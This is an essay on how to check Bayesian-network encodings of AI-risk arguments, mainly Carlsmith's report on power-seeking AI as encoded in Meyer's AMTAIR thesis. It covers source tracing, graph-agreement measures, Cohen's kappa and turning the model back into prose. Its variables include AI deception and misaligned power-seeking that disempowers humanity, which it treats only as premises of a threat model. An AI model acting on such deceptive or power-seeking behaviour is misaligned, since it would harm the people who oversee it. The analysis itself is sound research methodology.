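When an excerpt leaves out some tables, a checker can still test whether a value is possible. The Carlsmith network gives deployment a marginal probability of 0.70, and the probabilities in the deployment table range from 0.30 to 0.90, so 0.70 could be right. If strong incentives have a probability of 80 per cent, as in Carlsmith, and deception is independent of them, 0.70 requires a 22 per cent chance of deception. The checker could then see whether deception has roughly that probability in the file.

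Programs can avoid such contradictions by calculating numbers where possible instead of storing them. Vargdown, an argument format published on skills.cat, does this and also checks observations against a quotation from the source. However, calculating the total in the Carlsmith excerpt would give 20 per cent, which is consistent with the excerpt's other numbers but further from what he believes than the printed 5 per cent. A reader can tell which number to change only by checking Carlsmith's text.

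Some authors contradict themselves, as Soares did when he got different totals with three premises and with six. A single Bayesian network can't produce both totals, so whoever encodes the argument would need two models, or one model and a note about the conflict.

### Tracing claims to passages

Meyer prints descriptions of all 23 variables in the Carlsmith network but gives no page references, so a checker has to find the passages. Many of the variables match headings in Carlsmith's report, such as warning shots, deception and barriers to understanding. The wording is less faithful:

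| In Carlsmith's premises | In the network |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms "the best humans" at certain tasks | AI outperforms "humans" at such tasks |
| Aligned systems are "much harder" to build | They are "harder" to build |
| Power-seeking causes, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | Power-seeking is "high-impact" |
| Everything happens by 2070 | None of the 23 descriptions includes a date |

Each change makes a claim easier to satisfy, so Carlsmith's 40 per cent for alignment being *much* harder is probably too low for the network's version.

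The links between variables also need checking. Carlsmith lists barriers to understanding, adversarial dynamics and the stakes of error as "unusual difficulties" of alignment, but the network makes all three effects of misaligned power-seeking. This is defensible for adversarial dynamics, since a system that seeks power becomes an adversary. For barriers to understanding, it reverses Carlsmith's argument, in which they make alignment harder. No arrow leaves that variable, so a breakthrough that let people fully understand AI systems would not change the network's probability of catastrophe.

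A mismatch between a number and its source isn't always a copying error. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* attributes its six probabilities for Carlsmith's argument to the version that the MTAIR team used, and its footnotes give another set:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Chapter's main list | Chapter's footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systems feasible, 0.65 | Transformative AI this century, 0.80 | Systems exist by 2070, 0.65 |
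| 2 | Strong incentives, 0.80 | Systems pursue objectives, 0.95 | Alignment harder, 0.40 |
| 3 | Alignment much harder, 0.40 | Incentives to seek power, 0.40 | Misaligned systems deployed, 0.70 |
| 4 | High-impact power-seeking, 0.65 | Capable of existential threat, 0.65 | High-impact power-seeking, 0.65 |
| 5 | Humanity disempowered, 0.40 | Misaligned despite safety efforts, 0.50 | Humanity disempowered, 0.40 |
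| 6 | Existential catastrophe, 0.95 | Catastrophic outcome, 0.65 | Existential catastrophe, 0.95 |
| Product | 5.1% | 6.4% | 4.5% |

The footnotes are much closer to Carlsmith than the main list. They contain five of his six figures, attached to roughly the right claims. They omit the claim about strong incentives and add one about the deployment of misaligned systems at 0.70, the same figure Meyer uses in his policy example. The main list differs from Carlsmith but could still be an accurate copy of the MTAIR version, and checking this would require the MTAIR team's own file. According to the chapter, Carlsmith's report exists in several versions with slightly different estimates, so an encoder should record which one they used.

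How an encoding was made can be just as unclear. In the notebook that Meyer prints with his thesis, the extraction step stops with an error because a program for reading PDFs is missing. The notebook then displays a Carlsmith structure that this failed run could not have produced. That structure has 22 links under the format's rules, while *AMTAIR* reports 29, so the two may be different versions. AMTAIR's code saves the source, the time and the company whose language model it used. Saving the exact model and prompt as well would make an encoding easier to trace.

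To find what the model omits, the checker has to go through the text and look for each part of it in the model, because tracing the model back to the text only covers what the model includes. Carlsmith's fourth premise, for instance, concerns systems that seek power on some of the inputs they meet after deployment. The network's variable leaves out the inputs, so it misses the possibility that a system behaves well until it meets an unusual situation.

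### Measuring how close two graphs are

When two people encode the same text, someone has to measure how much their graphs differ. Here is a short invented text:

> Rival laboratories release models quickly, which shortens safety testing. Shorter testing makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident would bring stricter laws.

| Link | First encoder | Second encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals → Short testing | yes | yes |
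| Short testing → Accident | yes | yes |
| Accident → Laws | yes | no |
| Laws → Accident | no | yes |
| Rivals → Accident | no | yes |

Suppose the first graph is the reference. Precision is the share of the second encoder's links that are also in the reference, which is two of four, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the reference's links that the second encoder found, which is two of three, or 0.67. The F1 score combines them:

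F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

If neither graph has a better claim to be the reference, swapping them exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 the same.

Graph edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other. Here, the changes are deleting the link from rivals to accidents and reversing the link between accidents and laws, so the distance is 2, or 3 if a reversal counts as a deletion and an addition. Adding or removing a variable also counts as a change. Published distances are comparable only if they use the same counting rules.

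All these measures assume that somebody has already matched the variables. If one encoder writes "short testing" and the other "rushed evaluations", a person or program has to decide whether they mean the same thing.

The measures also leave out the probabilities. Two encoders could draw identical graphs, with an edit distance of 0, and still disagree about whether short testing makes accidents more or less likely. Reversing the first arrow in the first encoder's graph gives an edit distance of 1, but with suitable tables both versions give the same predictions unless someone intervenes, for example by making testing longer.

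### Two human encoders

Meyer worried that he had built his own intuitions into AMTAIR through its prompts and design, so he asked Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer to independently encode *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. He describes the two encoders as experienced in formal logic and argument analysis.

According to *AMTAIR*, their graphs had very similar structures. Both graphs included unaligned AGI, nuclear conflict, biological risks and environmental catastrophe, along with the same four ways in which current AI could contribute to these dangers: relations between states, corporate power, stable repressive regimes and poor political decisions. Social media recommender systems were hard to represent in both graphs, because the source paper discusses them several times in slightly different ways and it was unclear whether this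 meant one link or several.

They agreed much less about probabilities, such as the chance of nuclear conflict if AI compromises political decisions, and their estimates were up to 30 percentage points apart. The chapter attributes the gap to phrases such as "may intensify cyber warfare", which reasonable readers could, according to the chapter, place anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. But "may" often gives no odds. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from a format that requires a number where the paper has none, and two encoders who were free to leave a blank might have agreed.

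Differences of this size matter more in longer arguments. If one encoder gave each of three necessary steps a probability of 0.4 and the other gave each 0.7, their overall probabilities would be about 0.06 and 0.34.

The comparison is useful, but it involved only two people. The chapter gives the largest gap between their probabilities, but no average gap and no agreement coefficient for the structures. Elsewhere, the chapter mentions that the same two people encoded Carlsmith's report and that AMTAIR's probabilities fell within the range of theirs, but it gives no figures. That test is also easier to pass when the two people disagree more, because the range is wider. *Bucknall Case Study*, an appendix to the thesis, explains that the Bucknall paper was an ideal test case partly because it discusses its causal pathways explicitly. Agreement would probably be lower on a text that leaves more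 unstated.

The full validation is still only a plan. Five to ten experts would first work alone and then discuss their differences to separate mistakes from reasonable disagreements. The planned measures include graph edit distance, KL divergence for the probabilities, and whether the models favour the same policies.

Each person needed four to six hours, while AMTAIR took under two minutes. This makes the program at least 120 times faster, not counting the time needed to check its output. Checking the 23 variables, 29 links and 100 or so probabilities in the Carlsmith network at one minute each would take about two and a half hours.

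### Correcting for chance

A report of "high agreement" can be misleading, because most possible links in a large graph are ones that nobody would draw. Suppose two encoders each draw 29 links among the same 23 variables and have 20 of them in common. Ignoring the direction of the arrows, there are 253 pairs of variables, and the encoders agree on 235 of them, or 93 per cent. Two people who each placed 29 links at random would agree on about 80 per cent.

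Researchers who study argument mining, the automatic analysis of arguments in text, often use coefficients that correct for this. One of them is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, κ is (0.929 − 0.797) / (1 − 0.797), or 0.65. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Meyer's target of 70 to 80 per cent structural accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. Two random graphs would meet it if it counts pairs without a link, but it is far more demanding if it means an F1 score for links.

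A program's score cannot replace a measure of agreement between people. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 94.44 out of 100 for extracting arguments from AAEC, a collection of annotated essays, and 0.81 out of 1 for classifying the relations between statements into three types. Both scores measure how closely a program matches human annotations. If the annotators disagreed, a program could still score well by learning the preferences of whoever settled the final annotations.

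A 30-point gap between two encoders' probabilities is not surprising, given how differently the people in Belem and colleagues' experiment interpreted the same words.

### Translating the model back into prose

Few people can read a probability table as an argument, so another test is to turn the model back into sentences. Part of the Carlsmith network would read roughly like this:

> There is a 21 per cent chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity. If it does, an existential catastrophe is 95 per cent likely. There is a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe. Whether AI systems seek power in unintended ways affects how hard it is for people to understand advanced AI.

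The contradiction in the first three sentences is easier to notice here than in the file. The last sentence would surprise a reader who remembers that Carlsmith treats the difficulty of understanding AI as an obstacle to alignment.

Fixed templates are safer than a language model for producing these sentences, because a language model might recognise the argument and write what Carlsmith said even where the file differs. The templates should also describe the missing links that matter. For example, in the structure that Meyer prints, deception affects the catastrophe only through the decision to deploy, which in prose becomes "Once developers have decided whether to deploy a system, its ability to deceive people has no further effect on the risk." Carlsmith probably wouldn't accept this, since a deceptive system would also be harder to correct after deployment.

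A translation that sounds right is weak evidence that the model matches the original argument, because it reuses the descriptions in the model, which often come from the author. A stricter test would give the original to one group of readers and the translation to another, then ask both groups the same questions, such as whether better tools for understanding AI would reduce the risk. If the groups gave different answers, the model probably changed the argument.

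### Asking the author

The author can explain an ambiguous sentence better than anyone else. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* told reviewers of Carlsmith's report that he would answer questions by email or on a call. An encoder could likewise ask the author about ambiguous sentences before publishing a model.

Asking an author about the model's implications is probably more informative than showing them the whole graph and asking whether it looks right, since a neat diagram can be persuasive and few people will check 100 numbers. For example, Carlsmith's two versions of his argument imply a 15 per cent chance that alignment is much harder if incentives are weak. He could say whether he believes that or whether it only results from rounding.

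The encoder should also ask separately what the text meant and what the author believes now. Carlsmith has raised his estimate since publishing the report, so his current answers might not fit the original figures. Authors also forget their reasons, as happened after a few months with an arrow in Cottier and Shah's diagram. If an author wants to improve the argument, the result should be a new version with its own date.

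Sometimes the author won't have an answer. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers only for a loose sense of how they regarded each claim, and Carlsmith warns that he uses several concepts he would like to define more precisely. If he never had a definite meaning in mind, a precise reply years later would be a new decision about what the claim means.

### When a text supports several models

*The Validation Frontier*, another appendix to Meyer's thesis, argues that there is no single correct way to extract an argument from a text, because reasonable experts disagree even about the argument's basic structure. This seems right for many texts, but an encoding of Carlsmith that gives disempowerment a probability of 0.208 is still unacceptable, because no reasonable reading supports that number.

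Meyer's chapter *Discussion* suggests that differences between encodings can be useful, because they often reveal ambiguities that readers overlook. But they can also come from a bad encoder. In AMTAIR's first trial, about half of the variables were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards and repeated runs gave different structures. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* treats these as failures of the system. Someone who always attributed such differences to ambiguity in the text could never discover errors in the program.

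One way to separate the two causes is to start with a known network, write clear prose from it, and have the program encode that prose. Any differences from the original network would then mostly come from the program's mistakes. *Discussion* proposes related tests, such as giving the program texts with contradictions or circular reasoning, which it should flag instead of silently repairing. The chapter calls these tests essential but doesn't report running them.

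The same chapter gives an example of a sentence that it thinks people understand effortlessly. Current methods might achieve alignment, but economic incentives favour capability over safety, so "technical solutions alone appear insufficient". In fact, the sentence has at least two readings. The incentives may draw people and money away from safety research, so that nobody finds a solution. Or researchers may find one that developers don't use. Here are both readings with invented numbers:

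| | Nobody finds a solution | Developers don't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a solution | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Developers use it, if it exists | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Alignment succeeds | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Alignment succeeds, if a solution is certain | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Both models put the chance of alignment at 30 per cent, so comparing totals wouldn't reveal the ambiguity. But they give different estimates of how much a research breakthrough would help, so someone deciding whether to fund research or regulation needs to see both models.

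Publishing every reading quickly becomes impractical, because five sentences with two readings each give 32 models. An encoder could calculate all of them and publish only those that lead to different conclusions, with a note about the rest. Readers might still pick whichever version they already agreed with, but publishing only one model would hide that the encoder had chosen for them.

An average of the versions should be labelled as the encoder's estimate, because it mixes the author's uncertainty about AI with the encoder's uncertainty about what the author meant. The first reading puts the chance that alignment succeeds after a breakthrough at 100 per cent and the second puts it at 50 per cent, so an encoder who thought the second twice as likely as the first would get an average of 67 per cent. An author who meant either reading would not have given that figure.
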